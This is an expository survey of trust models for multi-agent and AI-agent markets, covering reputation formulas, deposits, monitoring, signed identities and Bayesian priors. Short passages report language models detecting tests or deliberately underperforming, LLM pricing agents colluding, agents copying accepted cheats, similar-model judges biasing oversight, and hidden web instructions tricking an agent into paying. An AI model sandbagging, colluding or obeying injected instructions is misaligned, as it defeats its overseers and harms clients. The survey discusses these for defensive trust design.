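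If several rules apply, FIRE takes the weighted average of their ratings and calculates how reliable it is. Suppose one rule rates team-mates 1 for quality, with a weight of 1, and another rates ordinary sellers −0.2, with a weight of 0.3. For a team-mate that is also an ordinary seller, the average is (1 × 1 + 0.3 × −0.2) / 1.3 = 0.72. Under FIRE's default settings, its reliability is 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reliability would have been 0.50 with the team-mate rule alone and 0.59 if both rules had given the same rating. Conflicting evidence can therefore leave the truster less certain than before, which seems right.

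Huynh tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 service providers, about half of which did their customers more harm than good. Customers that chose at random lost about 1 unit per interaction, on a scale from −10 to 10, while customers that used FIRE soon gained about 6. But Huynh left role-based trust out when testing the parts of the model separately, because it was too specific to each domain. The gains Huynh traced to particular parts came from other agents' reports and from references that providers showed to customers. FIRE's success is therefore not evidence that rules about relationships improve predictions.

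### Friendship as collateral

ReGreT uses a link as a sign that two agents are alike. A link can also be something valuable that the trustee would lose by cheating. *Trust and Social Collateral* (Karlan, Mobius, Rosenblat and Szeidl, 2009) develops this idea into a theory of informal lending. Borrowers who have no property to pledge can in effect pledge their friendships, which they stand to lose if they don't repay the loan.

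Suppose Ana wants to borrow from Ben. Their friendship is worth 20 to each of them, so that alone lets Ben safely lend her 20. They also have a mutual friend, Carla. Ana's friendship with Carla is worth 50, and Carla's friendship with Ben is worth 30. Carla can vouch for Ana, and if Ana doesn't pay, Carla has to cover the loss or lose Ben's friendship. She would pay up to 30 to keep it. Ana would rather pay Carla 30 than lose a friendship worth 50. Ben can therefore lend 20 + 30 = 50 in total.

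Ana has friendships worth 70 at stake, but Ben can't rely on the full 70. Carla would rather lose Ben as a friend than pay more than 30, so her support is worth only as much as the weaker of her two friendships. A second mutual friend, with friendships worth 40 and 10, would add only 10.

In a larger network, Karlan and colleagues calculate the limit as a maximum flow. If each friendship is a pipe whose capacity is the friendship's value, the most Ben can lend Ana is the most water that could flow between them through all the pipes at once. Ana's incentive to repay is similar to the supplier's incentive to deliver to protect its future orders, except that third parties add to what she can lose.

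The theory predicts that different networks suit different kinds of trust. In a dense network, where a person's friends mostly know each other, many routes connect any two members, so they can lend each other valuable things. A loose network reaches more people but provides less security for each loan, so it is better for small favours such as passing on information. By the same reasoning, an employer can believe a job reference from someone who would lose a valuable friendship with the employer by praising a poor candidate.

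Karlan and colleagues tested the theory with data on informal loans in Peru, using the time people spent together to measure the strength of their friendships. Their measure of trust between two people helped predict who borrowed from whom. This supports the theory, but people who spend a lot of time together also know each other's circumstances and may like helping each other, either of which could explain the loans. The result also doesn't show that the measure predicts who repays, which is what a lender most needs to know.

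The firms that run software agents have valuable relationships to lose, even though the agents themselves have no friendships. Suppose an agent represents an unknown supplier that has a large contract with one of the truster's long-standing partners. If the partner is willing to vouch for the supplier, the truster can rely on the supplier up to the value the partner places on its dealings with the truster. The truster can't rely on the contract alone if the partner hasn't agreed to vouch for the supplier.

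### Discounting reports from partners and rivals

Relationships also matter when the truster asks for advice. Ashri and colleagues give the example of a seller whose product is rated by another member of the same organisation. The truster should give this rating little weight, because the whole organisation gains from the sale.

The direction of error in a partner's report is less obvious. Ashri and colleagues describe a firm that could gain from exaggerating its partner's reliability, since a more profitable partner may be good for it too. The same firm might instead understate that reliability, so that the partner finds no other customers and remains dependent. If the truster can't tell which is happening, it should give the report less weight instead of adjusting it up or down.

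Ashri and colleagues' formula for this doesn't do what they intend. Suppose the truster depends on the reporter, and the reporter has a link to the trustee. If these links have intensities I₁ and I₂, the report gets a weight of (1 − k) × I₁ × I₂. With k = 0.9, two links of intensity 0.8 give a weight of 0.064, and two links of intensity 0.2 give 0.004. The report from the agent with more reason to mislead therefore counts sixteen times as much. Ashri and colleagues also describe the reporter and the trustee as collaborators in the text but treat them as competitors in the formula. A weight of 1 − k × I₁ × I₂ would be closer to the stated aim, giving 0.42 for the strong links and 0.96 for the weak ones.

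Several linked agents can do more damage than one. Ashri and colleagues consider three agents that all collaborate with each other, and conclude that they should trust each other fully. That trust may be justified, but the three could also form a cartel that profits at everyone else's expense. Ashri and colleagues leave it to the institution that runs the market to prevent this. If two members of the group give an outsider the same praise of the third, the outsider should at least not count it as two independent reports.

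A truster that doesn't know how agents are related can try to learn from results which witnesses to believe. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2016) proposes a model that adjusts which witnesses a truster consults, how much weight each one gets, and how much the truster relies on its own experience. Yu reports that the model is robust against witnesses who collude. But it needs the outcomes of some interactions before it can learn, so it can't protect a truster's first few decisions.

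### Learning the type of link by observation

Huynh agrees that partners may inflate each other's ratings and that competitors may deflate them, but chose to leave this out of FIRE because information about such relationships is often unavailable. In *A Trust and Reputation Model for Agent-Based Virtual Organisations*, Patel (2007) tried to solve that problem by having the truster infer these relationships from what it observes. The resulting model, TRAVOS-R, extends TRAVOS, an earlier model that gives less weight to reporters whose past reports were inaccurate.

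TRAVOS has trouble with reporters whose bias depends on which agent they are describing. A truster can learn to correct for a reporter that exaggerates every agent's reliability by the same amount. But if the reporter overrates its partners and underrates its rivals, its errors go in both directions, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate any particular report is.

TRAVOS-R distinguishes four possible relationships between two agents: they compete, they cooperate, the first depends on the second, or the second depends on the first. The truster looks for signs of these relationships in how the agents interact. For example, if a company that assembles services from several providers rejects a provider's bid even though it is lower than the others, this suggests that the company and the provider compete. If the company accepts a worse bid, it may be cooperating with the provider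 that made it.

The truster needs a table of how likely each signal is under each type of link. In one of Patel's examples, a signal has a probability of 0.5 if the two agents compete, 0.2 if they cooperate, 0.2 if the first agent depends on the second and 0.1 if the second depends on the first. If the truster initially considers all four links equally likely, Bayes' rule gives competition a probability of 0.5 after one such signal.

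A single interaction can mislead, so Patel separates the link in one episode from the lasting link between the agents. Two colleagues who write papers together may play each other in a tennis tournament and still be colleagues. The truster therefore classifies each episode by its most likely link and counts how often each type occurs. After six episodes classified as competition, its estimate for competition is 7/8, calculated the same way the Beta Reputation System handles successes and failures. This classification discards some information, because an episode that was probably competitive counts as much as one that was certainly competitive.

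The truster then corrects each report for the relationship between the reporter and the trustee. Let E be the level of trust that the report expresses and δ the truster's confidence that it has identified the relationship correctly. If the reporter and trustee compete, the truster raises E by δ × E × (1 − E). If they cooperate, it lowers E by δ × E². Patel assumes that a reporter who depends on the trustee will understate its quality, because lower demand keeps the trustee available and cheap. Patel also assumes that if the trustee depends on the reporter, the reporter will overstate the trustee's quality, because the reporter will get some of the extra work.

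The table shows Patel's worked example, in which the truster needs a phone service and a web content service, and δ is 0.6. All the reports come from the same company.

| Provider | Link to the reporter | Reporter's real experience | Report | Corrected report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone service A | Competes with it | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Phone service B | Cooperates with it | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
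| Web content C | Reporter depends on C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Web content D | D depends on the reporter | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

A truster that believed the reports would choose B and D, the worse provider of each service. The corrected values put the providers in the right order, although they still differ from the reporter's real experience.

The same corrections can badly distort an honest report. If a cooperating reporter truthfully reports 0.90, the truster lowers it to 0.41. If the truster is completely sure that the reporter and trustee cooperate, it lowers a perfect report of 1 to 0 but a report of 0.5 only to 0.25, so a better report can make the trustee look worse.

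Patel compared TRAVOS-R with TRAVOS in simulations where every pair of providers had one of the four links. Of the twelve possible signals, three were typical of each type of link, and an interaction produced one of those three 90% of the time. Patel varied how many signals the truster saw, how well the providers knew each other, how many earlier reports the truster had been able to check and what share of the reporters was biased. Patel then measured the average error in the truster's estimates over 50 runs.

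When most or all reporters were biased, TRAVOS-R usually made smaller errors than TRAVOS, even if the truster had been able to check many earlier reports. In the best case, TRAVOS-R's average error fell from 0.25 to 0.05 as the truster saw more signals, with little further improvement after about five.

When all reporters were honest, TRAVOS instead did slightly better than TRAVOS-R once the truster had checked about ten earlier reports. If the honest reporters also had no experience of each other, more signals made TRAVOS-R worse, because it kept correcting reports that needed no correction. A truster therefore needs to know roughly how common biased reports are to choose between the two models. It might assume that bias is common where sellers rate their rivals, and less common where customers rate sellers.

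These results show that the corrections work when reporters lie in the way TRAVOS-R assumes, by praising their partners and criticizing their rivals. Patel considered that a reporter might instead praise a rival so that the rival wins a contract and fails, but judged this less likely because the false praise would damage the reporter's own standing. The simulations didn't include reporters that did this, or partners that criticized each other.

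The truster also needs a reasonably good table of signals. In the best case, using an accurate table lowered the truster's average error by 0.2 compared with treating every signal as uninformative. With a partly wrong table, the error was only about 0.05 higher than with the accurate one. Patel explains that much of the wrong table treated all the links as equally likely, which kept the truster's confidence low and its corrections small. A table that was confidently wrong throughout might do much more harm.

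### Shared operators, models and developers

AI agents can share an operator, an underlying model or a developer, and each of these tells the truster something different.

A shared operator is the best evidence of shared interests. Language models mostly carry out their operators' instructions, including dishonest ones, so if an operator has cheated through one agent, a truster should be wary of its other agents, even if they use a different model. The truster should also discount these agents' praise for each other, just as it would discount praise from colleagues in Ashri's example. If it reads three good reviews of an agent and learns that two came from the agent's own operator, it should count only the third as an outside opinion.

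If two agents run on the same model, more can be inferred about their abilities and typical mistakes than about their interests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, random errors would match only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture tended to make more similar errors, but the more accurate models made similar errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

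Overlap between agents' mistakes matters to a truster that uses one agent to check another's work. Suppose each of two agents misses 10% of the faults in a piece of code. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the faults will get past both. If the second agent misses half of the faults that the first one misses, 5% will. Two agents from different companies may therefore be a much weaker safeguard than they appear.

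Similar models can also be biased judges of each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that a model used as a judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. The judge had nothing to gain from this bias, so a truster that checked only for common ownership or business ties would miss it. The truster should also find out which model a reviewer uses.

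Agents with the same model can behave differently. In Vaid's experiments, for example, agents with the same model broke a rule far more often after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. One copy's good record is therefore useful evidence about another only if the two have similar instructions and have seen similar things.

A shared developer is the weakest evidence of the three, because models from the same developer differed greatly in how often they cooperated in Affonso's games. A truster that knows only who developed an agent's model can't tell which model's record applies.

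Agents with no prior link to each other can also act against a truster's interests. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language-model agents set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. High prices are profitable for sellers whatever models they use, so this doesn't show that a shared model causes collusion. But a buyer who had checked the sellers for common owners and found none would still have paid too much.

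## Creating evidence with contracts, monitoring, deposits and credentials

A truster can look for norms, incentives and relationships and still know almost nothing about a newcomer. If every truster avoids the risk by refusing newcomers, no newcomer ever gets a record. Burnett, Norman and Sycara, in *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2011), call such a system "paralysed". They are describing systems where agents constantly come and go and work in temporary teams, so few stay long enough to become well known. A truster in such a system can create evidence by setting terms that make a first job worth the risk, then learning from how it goes.

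### Five choices for a first job

In the model, a task either succeeds or fails, and the trustee chooses between high and low effort. High effort costs the trustee more and usually makes success more likely. The truster has five choices:

1. **Simple delegation.** It pays a fixed fee and leaves the effort to the trustee.
2. **Delegation without monitoring.** It pays according to the result.
3. **Delegation with monitoring.** It spends something to observe the trustee's effort, and pays according to that effort.
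4. **Delegation with a reputational incentive.** It pays according to the result, but pays less because a good result will also improve the trustee's reputation.
5. **Abstention.** It keeps the task, or delegates a less risky one.

The truster works out the best contract for each candidate under each of the first four and offers the most profitable one if it beats abstaining. If the candidate refuses, the truster tries another.

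In Burnett and colleagues' simulation, the truster gains 12 from success and loses 1 from failure. High effort costs the trustee 2, low effort costs 1, and a trustee that refuses the job gets 1. The fixed fee for high effort is therefore 2 + 1 = 3. If the truster puts the probability of success at p, simple delegation brings it 12p − (1 − p) − 3 = 13p − 4 on average. This is positive when p is above 0.31, so even a stranger rated 0.5 is worth hiring. But once paid, the trustee can make the low effort and keep the difference.

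### Paying for results

A contract that pays by result has to meet two constraints. The incentive compatibility constraint requires the effort the truster wants to be the trustee's most profitable choice. The participation constraint requires the trustee to expect to gain at least as much from taking the job as from refusing it.

Suppose a task succeeds with probability 0.9 under high effort and 0.6 under low effort, and the truster pays only for success. On average, the trustee gains 0.9 × payment − 2 from high effort and 0.6 × payment − 1 from low effort. At a payment of 3.33, both equal about 1, which is also what the trustee gets by refusing. At 3.40, high effort is the trustee's best option, and the truster pays about 3.06 on average, only slightly more than the fixed fee.

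This works only if the truster knows how much effort raises the chance of success. If low effort actually succeeds 80% of the time, the trustee expects 1.72 from low effort and 1.06 from high effort, so it will choose low effort. The truster would have to pay 10 for each success to get high effort.

### What monitoring is worth

To write a good contract, the truster needs to know how a trustee performs at each level of effort, which it can learn by monitoring. But monitoring takes resources. Burnett and colleagues give the example of a manager who can install cameras quite cheaply but must then spend time checking the footage.

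To decide whether monitoring is worth its cost, the truster calculates how much it would trust the agent after one more success and after one more failure, and what it would expect to gain from the next job in each case. The value of monitoring is the difference between the gain it expects now and the larger of those two expected gains.

For a newcomer whose probability of success under high effort is 0.5, the truster's expected gain is 13 × 0.5 − 4 = 2.5. If the truster updates its trust as in the Beta Reputation System, a success would raise the probability to 0.67 and the expected gain to 4.67, while a failure would lower both to 0.33. The value of monitoring is 4.67 − 2.5 = 2.17, just above the simulation's monitoring cost of 2. After one success, another would raise the expected gain only from 4.67 to 5.75, so monitoring would be worth 1.08 and the truster should stop monitoring.

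Burnett and colleagues' formula overstates what monitoring contributes to the next decision because it counts only the better of the two outcomes. The usual way to value information is to ask whether it could change a decision. Here the truster would hire the newcomer again after either result, so a single observation doesn't affect its next choice. The observation could matter later, since after two failures the probability would be 0.25 and the truster should stop hiring, but the formula leaves this out.

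### Reputation as part of the pay

The fourth choice uses the trustee's concern for future work. Burnett and colleagues assume that an agent with a worse reputation must accept less profit to stay competitive. They multiply an agent's probability of failure by the profit it insists on, and assume that trusters prefer agents for which this product is low.

Suppose the best rival has a reputation of 0.8 and insists on a profit of 1, which gives (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.2. A newcomer rated 0.5 can match this only by accepting a profit of 0.4. If it succeeds, its rating rises to 0.67 and it can ask for 0.6 next time. If it fails, it can ask for only 0.3. Success is therefore worth 0.3 more to the newcomer than failure, before any payment, so the truster can reduce the difference between what it pays for success and for failure by 0.3.

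If the newcomer can change its name, part of this incentive disappears, because after a failure it would do better to return as a stranger and ask for 0.4 than to keep its name and ask for 0.3. A trustee with no competitors has no reputational incentive in this model, because trusters have nobody else to choose.

### What the simulation found

Burnett and colleagues simulated 40 trusters and 500 trustees over 500 steps. The agents worked in groups of ten that broke up after five steps. At each step, every agent had a 1% chance of leaving, and a new agent of the same type replaced any that left. The trustees came in five types, which the trusters couldn't see. For each job, the program drew a quality score from a bell curve that depended on the trustee's type and effort, and the truster counted any score above 0.5 as a success. The chances of success in the table follow from those curves.

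| Type | Average quality, low effort | Average quality, high effort | Chance of success, low effort | Chance of success, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 31% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31% | 31% |

Paying a Type 4 agent to try harder gets the truster fewer successes. The agent's low-effort work is so erratic that it sometimes turns out very well, whereas its high-effort work is reliably poor.

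With simple delegation, trusters gained about 1.8 per interaction. When they wrote contracts that paid by result but couldn't monitor, they gained about zero, because they never found out how effort affected each trustee's results. A sophisticated contract therefore did worse than a plain fee when the truster lacked the knowledge to design it. When trusters could also monitor, their gain rose to around 2.4 by the end, and adding reputational incentives raised it to about 3.6. They monitored a lot at first and less as they learned, but never stopped, because new agents kept arriving.

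The last improvement may be smaller than it looks. Trusters deduct the reputational incentive from what they pay, and Burnett and colleagues measured only the trusters' gains, so some of the extra 1.2 may have come from the trustees. The model also assumes that trustees reveal their costs to the truster, but a trustee could earn more than it should by exaggerating them.

### How large a deposit has to be

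A trustee with no reputation and no expectation of future orders can still have something to lose if it puts down a deposit. Suppose a supplier would gain 15 by secretly using cheap parts, and the buyer detects this half the time. If the supplier forfeits a deposit D whenever the buyer catches it, cheating costs it 0.5 × D on average. The deposit deters a supplier that cares only about money if

0.5 × D ≥ 15, so D ≥ 15 / 0.5 = 30.

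A deposit of exactly 30 leaves the supplier indifferent, so the buyer should ask for slightly more. Future profit that the supplier would lose if caught counts the same way as the deposit, so if that profit is worth 10 today, a deposit of 20 is enough.

The calculation is sensitive to the chance of detection, which buyers can easily overestimate because they never hear about the betrayals they miss. The table shows what happens if the buyer assumes a chance of 0.5 and asks for 30.

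| Actual chance of detection | Average loss from cheating | Supplier's net gain from cheating | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 21 | −6 | 21.4 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 6 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 12 | 150 |

Using an average doesn't solve the problem. If the buyer thinks the chance of detection is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, the average is 0.5, but the deposit of 30 that would be enough at 0.5 works only if the chance is actually 0.7. The buyer needs a deposit of 50 to cover both cases. Strictly, the supplier's own estimate of the chance is what matters, and a supplier that wrongly thinks it can't be caught will cheat however large the deposit is.

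A buyer can inspect fewer orders by requiring a larger deposit. If an inspection costs 2 and always reveals cheap parts, inspecting a random half of orders costs an average of 1 per order and requires a deposit of 30. Inspecting a random tenth costs only 0.2 per order but requires a deposit of 150. In theory, the second arrangement is cheaper for the buyer and just as effective.

In practice, a large deposit can drive away honest suppliers. If the buyer wrongly claims the deposit on 4% of honest orders, the supplier loses an average of 1.2 per order with a deposit of 30, and 6 with a deposit of 150. If it makes a profit of 10 on each order, losing 6 may be enough to make it leave, so the participation constraint also limits the size of the deposit. False claims weaken the deterrent as well, because a supplier can lose its deposit even if it is honest. With a 50% chance of detection, the deposit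 has to rise from 30 to 15 / (0.5 − 0.04), or about 33. And if the buyer gets to keep forfeited deposits, it has a reason to make false claims.

An honest supplier normally gets its deposit back, so a deposit is fairer than the entry fees that Friedman and Resnick considered. However, good newcomers without savings may still be unable to pay it.

Like other penalties, a deposit does little to make a trustee more competent, but it may help the truster screen out incompetent suppliers if they lose it for any failure. A supplier that knows it botches half its orders would expect to lose half its deposits, and will probably look for a less demanding customer.

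### Can supervision backfire?

All of this assumes that people work at least as well under control as without it. But some people do more than anyone could force them to, and they may stop doing the extra work if the truster treats them with suspicion.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a game between a worker and an employer. The worker had 120 points and chose how many to give up, and the employer received two points for each one given up. Before the worker chose, the employer could either set a minimum or leave the choice free. A selfish worker would give exactly the minimum if there was one and nothing otherwise, so if workers are selfish, setting a minimum should always earn the employer more.

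| Minimum the employer could impose | Average given under the minimum | Average given when free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Most workers gave less when the employer imposed a minimum. The lowest minimum did the most harm because it offended workers without forcing them to give much. A minimum of 20 forced them to give enough to roughly offset the lost goodwill. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

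Later experiments found a smaller effect. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the low and medium conditions four times with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but the costs were usually too small to cancel much of control's benefit. Yet participants answered the original study's questions about imaginary workplaces much as the original participants had.

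To investigate this difference, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ran the game with another 228 people, who received the same fee whatever they chose. The hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits in this version. People seem to object to control more when objecting doesn't reduce their pay. A truster that asks suppliers how they would feel about inspections will therefore probably hear more resentment than it would later see in their work.

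Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe the evidence from different countries as mixed and suggest that institutions could also affect how people react, though they note that systematic evidence is lacking.

These games also tested a minimum that the employer imposed on one particular person, and they involved no monitoring or deposits. A supplier might take less offence at an inspection that every new supplier has to go through. Still, the results for the lowest minimum are a reason to avoid token controls, because a deposit far too small to deter a cheat could irritate an honest supplier.

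*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, cites experiments in which advanced language models detected that they were being tested, or deliberately underperformed on tests. If an AI agent behaves well only when it detects monitoring, a truster that monitors the first few jobs and then stops won't have learned how the agent behaves unmonitored. Random checks that the agent can't recognise would give better evidence than an announced trial period.

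### What a signed identity proves

A truster also has to establish which AI agent it is dealing with. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of protocols for this. Each agent has an identity card that records its developer, its operator, a digital fingerprint of its code, the environment where it runs and the maximum permissions it can ever have. A central registry checks these details and signs the card, much as certificate authorities do for websites.

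When two agents meet, each has to sign a fresh random number with its private key. A separate, protected program holds this key, so an impostor can't pass this check with just a copy of the card. The agents can then use only permissions that appear on both cards. If one card allows reading files and sending payments, and the other allows reading files and searching the web, the agents can only read files during the session. An agent can create helpers, but it can't give them permissions that it lacks.

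The table separates what each kind of credential or record proves from what a truster still has to find out.

| Credential or record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity card | Who made the agent, which code it has and who runs it | Whether it will do the job |
| Permission limit | The most the agent may do | Whether it will misuse what it may do |
| Skill credential | A named distributor supplied this skill to this agent | How well the agent uses the skill |
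| Signed log | The agent recorded these actions, and nobody has altered the record since | What the agent will do next |
| Signed receipt for a finished task | A particular client accepted the work | Whether that client is honest and checked properly |

Zou and colleagues write that the system secures "identity and authorization limits, not cognitive correctness". For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page that get an agent to send a payment its card allows, even though every signature would be valid. Tomašev and colleagues likewise warn that outsiders can trick an agent with valid credentials into misusing them.

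Proof of identity is useful to the extent that the truster knows something about the party it identifies. Suppose an agent claims to belong to a firm whose agents deliver 90% of the time, while impostors deliver 20% of the time. If the truster thinks the claim is 60% likely to be true, it should expect delivery with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Valid proof of identity raises this to 0.9. But if the truster has never heard of the firm and would assign any unknown firm a 0.5 probability of delivering, the proof confirms the firm's name and leaves the probability at 0.5. Many agents in the ERC-8004 registry have a verifiable identity with nothing informative attached to it.

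A card that names the operator also makes penalties harder to escape, but how much harder depends on how the registry checks operators. InterSAGE can accept a login through a service such as Google or GitHub. Somebody who can open a second account may be able to get a second card, which could bring back the problem of names that are easy to replace. The card also records how thoroughly the registry verified the agent's identity, so a truster can require a minimum level of verification, and should do so for a large order.

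The code fingerprint has a similar gap. If the agent relied on a model hosted by another company, that company could replace the model and the fingerprint would still match.

InterSAGE is still a design, and Zou and colleagues leave formal proofs, performance measurements and trial attacks to later work. They also acknowledge that the whole system depends on the registry, and that anyone who stole its signing key could do catastrophic damage.

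### Staked deposits between AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose deposits for AI agents similar to the supplier's. Before starting a job, the agent locks up a sum in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money under agreed conditions. The contract also holds the client's payment. Once the agent delivers, the work counts as satisfactory unless the client objects within a set period and puts up a matching sum. If automatic checks can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the contract returns the agent's deposit or takes it away.

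The matching sum discourages clients from making false accusations. It probably also discourages some true ones, because a client with weak evidence may accept bad work rather than risk more money. Failures that clients don't challenge, or discover only after the period has ended, lower the effective chance of detection, and a late discovery can harm only the agent's reputation.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* includes a sample bid in which an agent offers to do a job for 5.00 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and stakes 0.50. Suppose the agent could submit worthless work at no cost to itself, with a 50% chance of being caught by the client, in which case the contract would withhold the payment and take the stake. Cheating would then earn it 0.5 × 5.00 − 0.5 × 0.50 = 2.25 on average. Honest work earns 5.00 minus its cost, so honesty is better only if the work costs less than 2.75.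 Without the stake, the limit would be 2.50. The risk of losing the payment therefore deters cheating ten times as much as the risk of losing the stake, because it lowers the average gain from cheating by 2.50 rather than 0.25.

Neither amount would protect a client whose data the agent could sell for 1,000. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest using stakes to make it expensive for one operator to flood a market with bids from fake agents, and a small stake is better suited to that. An operator who submits 10,000 bids with a stake of 0.50 each has to lock up 5,000.

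Better checking reduces the deposit a job requires. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a task until the client can verify each piece, for example by running automated tests on each part of a program. In the supplier's case, raising the chance of detection from 0.5 to 1 would halve the necessary deposit. An agent can also sometimes supply a mathematical proof that it ran a calculation correctly, without revealing the data, but the client still has to know that it asked for the right calculation. For a task such as designing an attractive logo, people may disagree about whether the agent succeeded.

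Checking gets harder when the trustee delegates work. If agent A hires B, and B hires C, A may have no contract with C and no way to observe its work. Under the proposal, B checks C's work, signs a report and remains liable to A for the result. A must then judge how well B checks other agents' work, which is a separate skill from doing the work.

### Starting with small jobs

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving agents more authority as they earn trust. An agent with little trust would face a cap on the value of its transactions and compulsory oversight, while one with a good reputation would work with little supervision. The cap helps a truster with no information by limiting the loss on each job while a record builds up. A truster who starts at a probability of 0.5 and updates it as in the Beta Reputation System would reach 0.9 after eight successes in a row.

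Eight small successes are weaker evidence about a large job. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can inflate their records by taking only easy, low-risk tasks, and a dishonest agent can behave well until the cap rises. The truster can reduce this second risk by basing the cap on what the agent would lose by cheating, as well as on its record. With a deposit of 10 and a 50% chance of detection, the agent expects to lose 5 by cheating, so the truster should offer it only jobs on which it could gain less than 5 by cheating. Before offering a job on which the agent could gain 20, the truster should ask for a deposit of more than 40 or find a better way to check the work, even if the agent's record is good.

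## Combining the evidence into a probability and testing it

A truster that has checked a newcomer's norms, incentives and relationships, and perhaps asked for a deposit, may have half a dozen facts about whether to trust it. The truster needs to combine them into a single probability, which should give way to the newcomer's own record once there is one. The Beta Reputation System allows for both because its starting distribution doesn't have to be flat.

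### Starting from similar agents

The simplest starting point is the record of similar newcomers. If they complete 70% of their jobs, and the truster gives this figure the weight of ten observations, the truster starts from Beta(7,3) instead of Beta(1,1). It then adds the trustee's own successes to the first number and failures to the second.

| Trustee's record | Trust, starting from Beta(7,3) | Trust, starting from Beta(1,1) |
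|---|---|---|
| No jobs | 7/10 = 0.70 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 1 success in 5 jobs | 8/15 = 0.53 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 10 successes in 50 jobs | 17/60 = 0.28 | 11/52 = 0.21 |
| 100 successes in 500 jobs | 107/510 = 0.21 | 101/502 = 0.20 |

This trustee succeeds only a fifth of the time. After five jobs, the truster still thinks the trustee slightly more likely to succeed than to fail, because the prior counts as ten imaginary observations, which outweigh the five real ones. After fifty jobs the record outweighs the prior, and after five hundred the prior hardly matters.

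The comparison group should resemble the newcomer in the ways that affect its behaviour. For a new courier firm that has paid a deposit, the best group might be other new courier firms that paid a similar deposit. Their success rate includes the effects of the deposit and the trade's norms, so the truster doesn't have to estimate those separately. But a narrower group is smaller, and the truster may find only two or three such firms.

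The weight of ten should depend on how alike the members are. If nearly all of them succeed about 70% of the time, the average is a good guide to the next one. If some always succeed and others nearly always fail, it isn't. Let m be the average success rate and s the standard deviation of the members' individual rates. The beta distribution with this average and spread has a weight of

n = m(1 − m)/s² − 1.

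With m = 0.7, a standard deviation of 0.14 gives a weight of about 10, one of 0.05 gives 83, and one of 0.30 gives only 1.3. With a weight of 1.3, a single real job counts almost as much as everything the truster knows about the group.

Here s has to be the spread of the members' underlying success rates, which is smaller than the spread of their observed rates. Suppose every member has a 0.7 chance of success on each job and has done five jobs. Luck alone will give their observed rates a standard deviation of about 0.20. A truster that used 0.20 as s would give the average a weight of about 4, but it should get far more because the members are identical.

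### Learned stereotypes and the HABIT model

A truster with many past partners may not know which of their features matter. Teacy and colleagues describe a method for learning this from data, which Burnett, Norman and Sycara proposed in 2010. Each past partner has a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it holds a qualification or belongs to a certain organisation, and a trust value based on the truster's experience. A program fits a formula that predicts the trust values from the features, then applies it to the newcomer. This formula is a learned stereotype, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether accreditation matters more than location.

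Trusters can also share their stereotypes, which helps a truster that has never met a member of the newcomer's group. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013), in *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, report that stereotypes can complement existing trust models and increase confidence in evaluations when direct experience and other agents' reports are scarce. They also use stereotypes to detect bias in the opinions agents receive from each other. Teacy and colleagues point out that sharing stereotypes relies on agents being truthful.

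They mainly criticize the 2010 method for ignoring how uncertain the starting value is. The method learns from the truster's opinion of every agent the truster has observed at least once, even if little evidence supports that opinion. A truster that has met two members of a trade association and one that has met fifty could both give the next member a starting value of 0.9, although the first has much less evidence for it.

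Teacy and colleagues' model, HABIT (Hierarchical And Bayesian Inferred Trust), has two levels. The lower level describes how each known trustee behaves and how sure the truster is of that description. The upper level describes how behaviour varies across trustees, and the truster uses it to predict how a newcomer will behave.

One version of the upper level assumes that a new trustee behaves either like one of the n trustees the truster already knows or like none of them. The chance that it is like none of them is c/(c + n), where the designer chooses the constant c. Suppose c is 1, the truster expects an unfamiliar kind of trustee to succeed half the time, and each known member of the association has a trust value of 0.9. With two known members, the newcomer's trust value starts at 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.77. With fifty, it starts at 0.89.

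This version can also represent a group that contains two very different kinds of agent. Suppose 70% of new names belong to honest agents that succeed nine times out of ten, and 30% to old offenders that succeed one time in ten. A newcomer's chance of success on its first job is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If that job fails, the newcomer is probably an old offender, and its chance of success on the next job falls to 0.26. A beta distribution with the same average and a weight of ten would still give 0.60.

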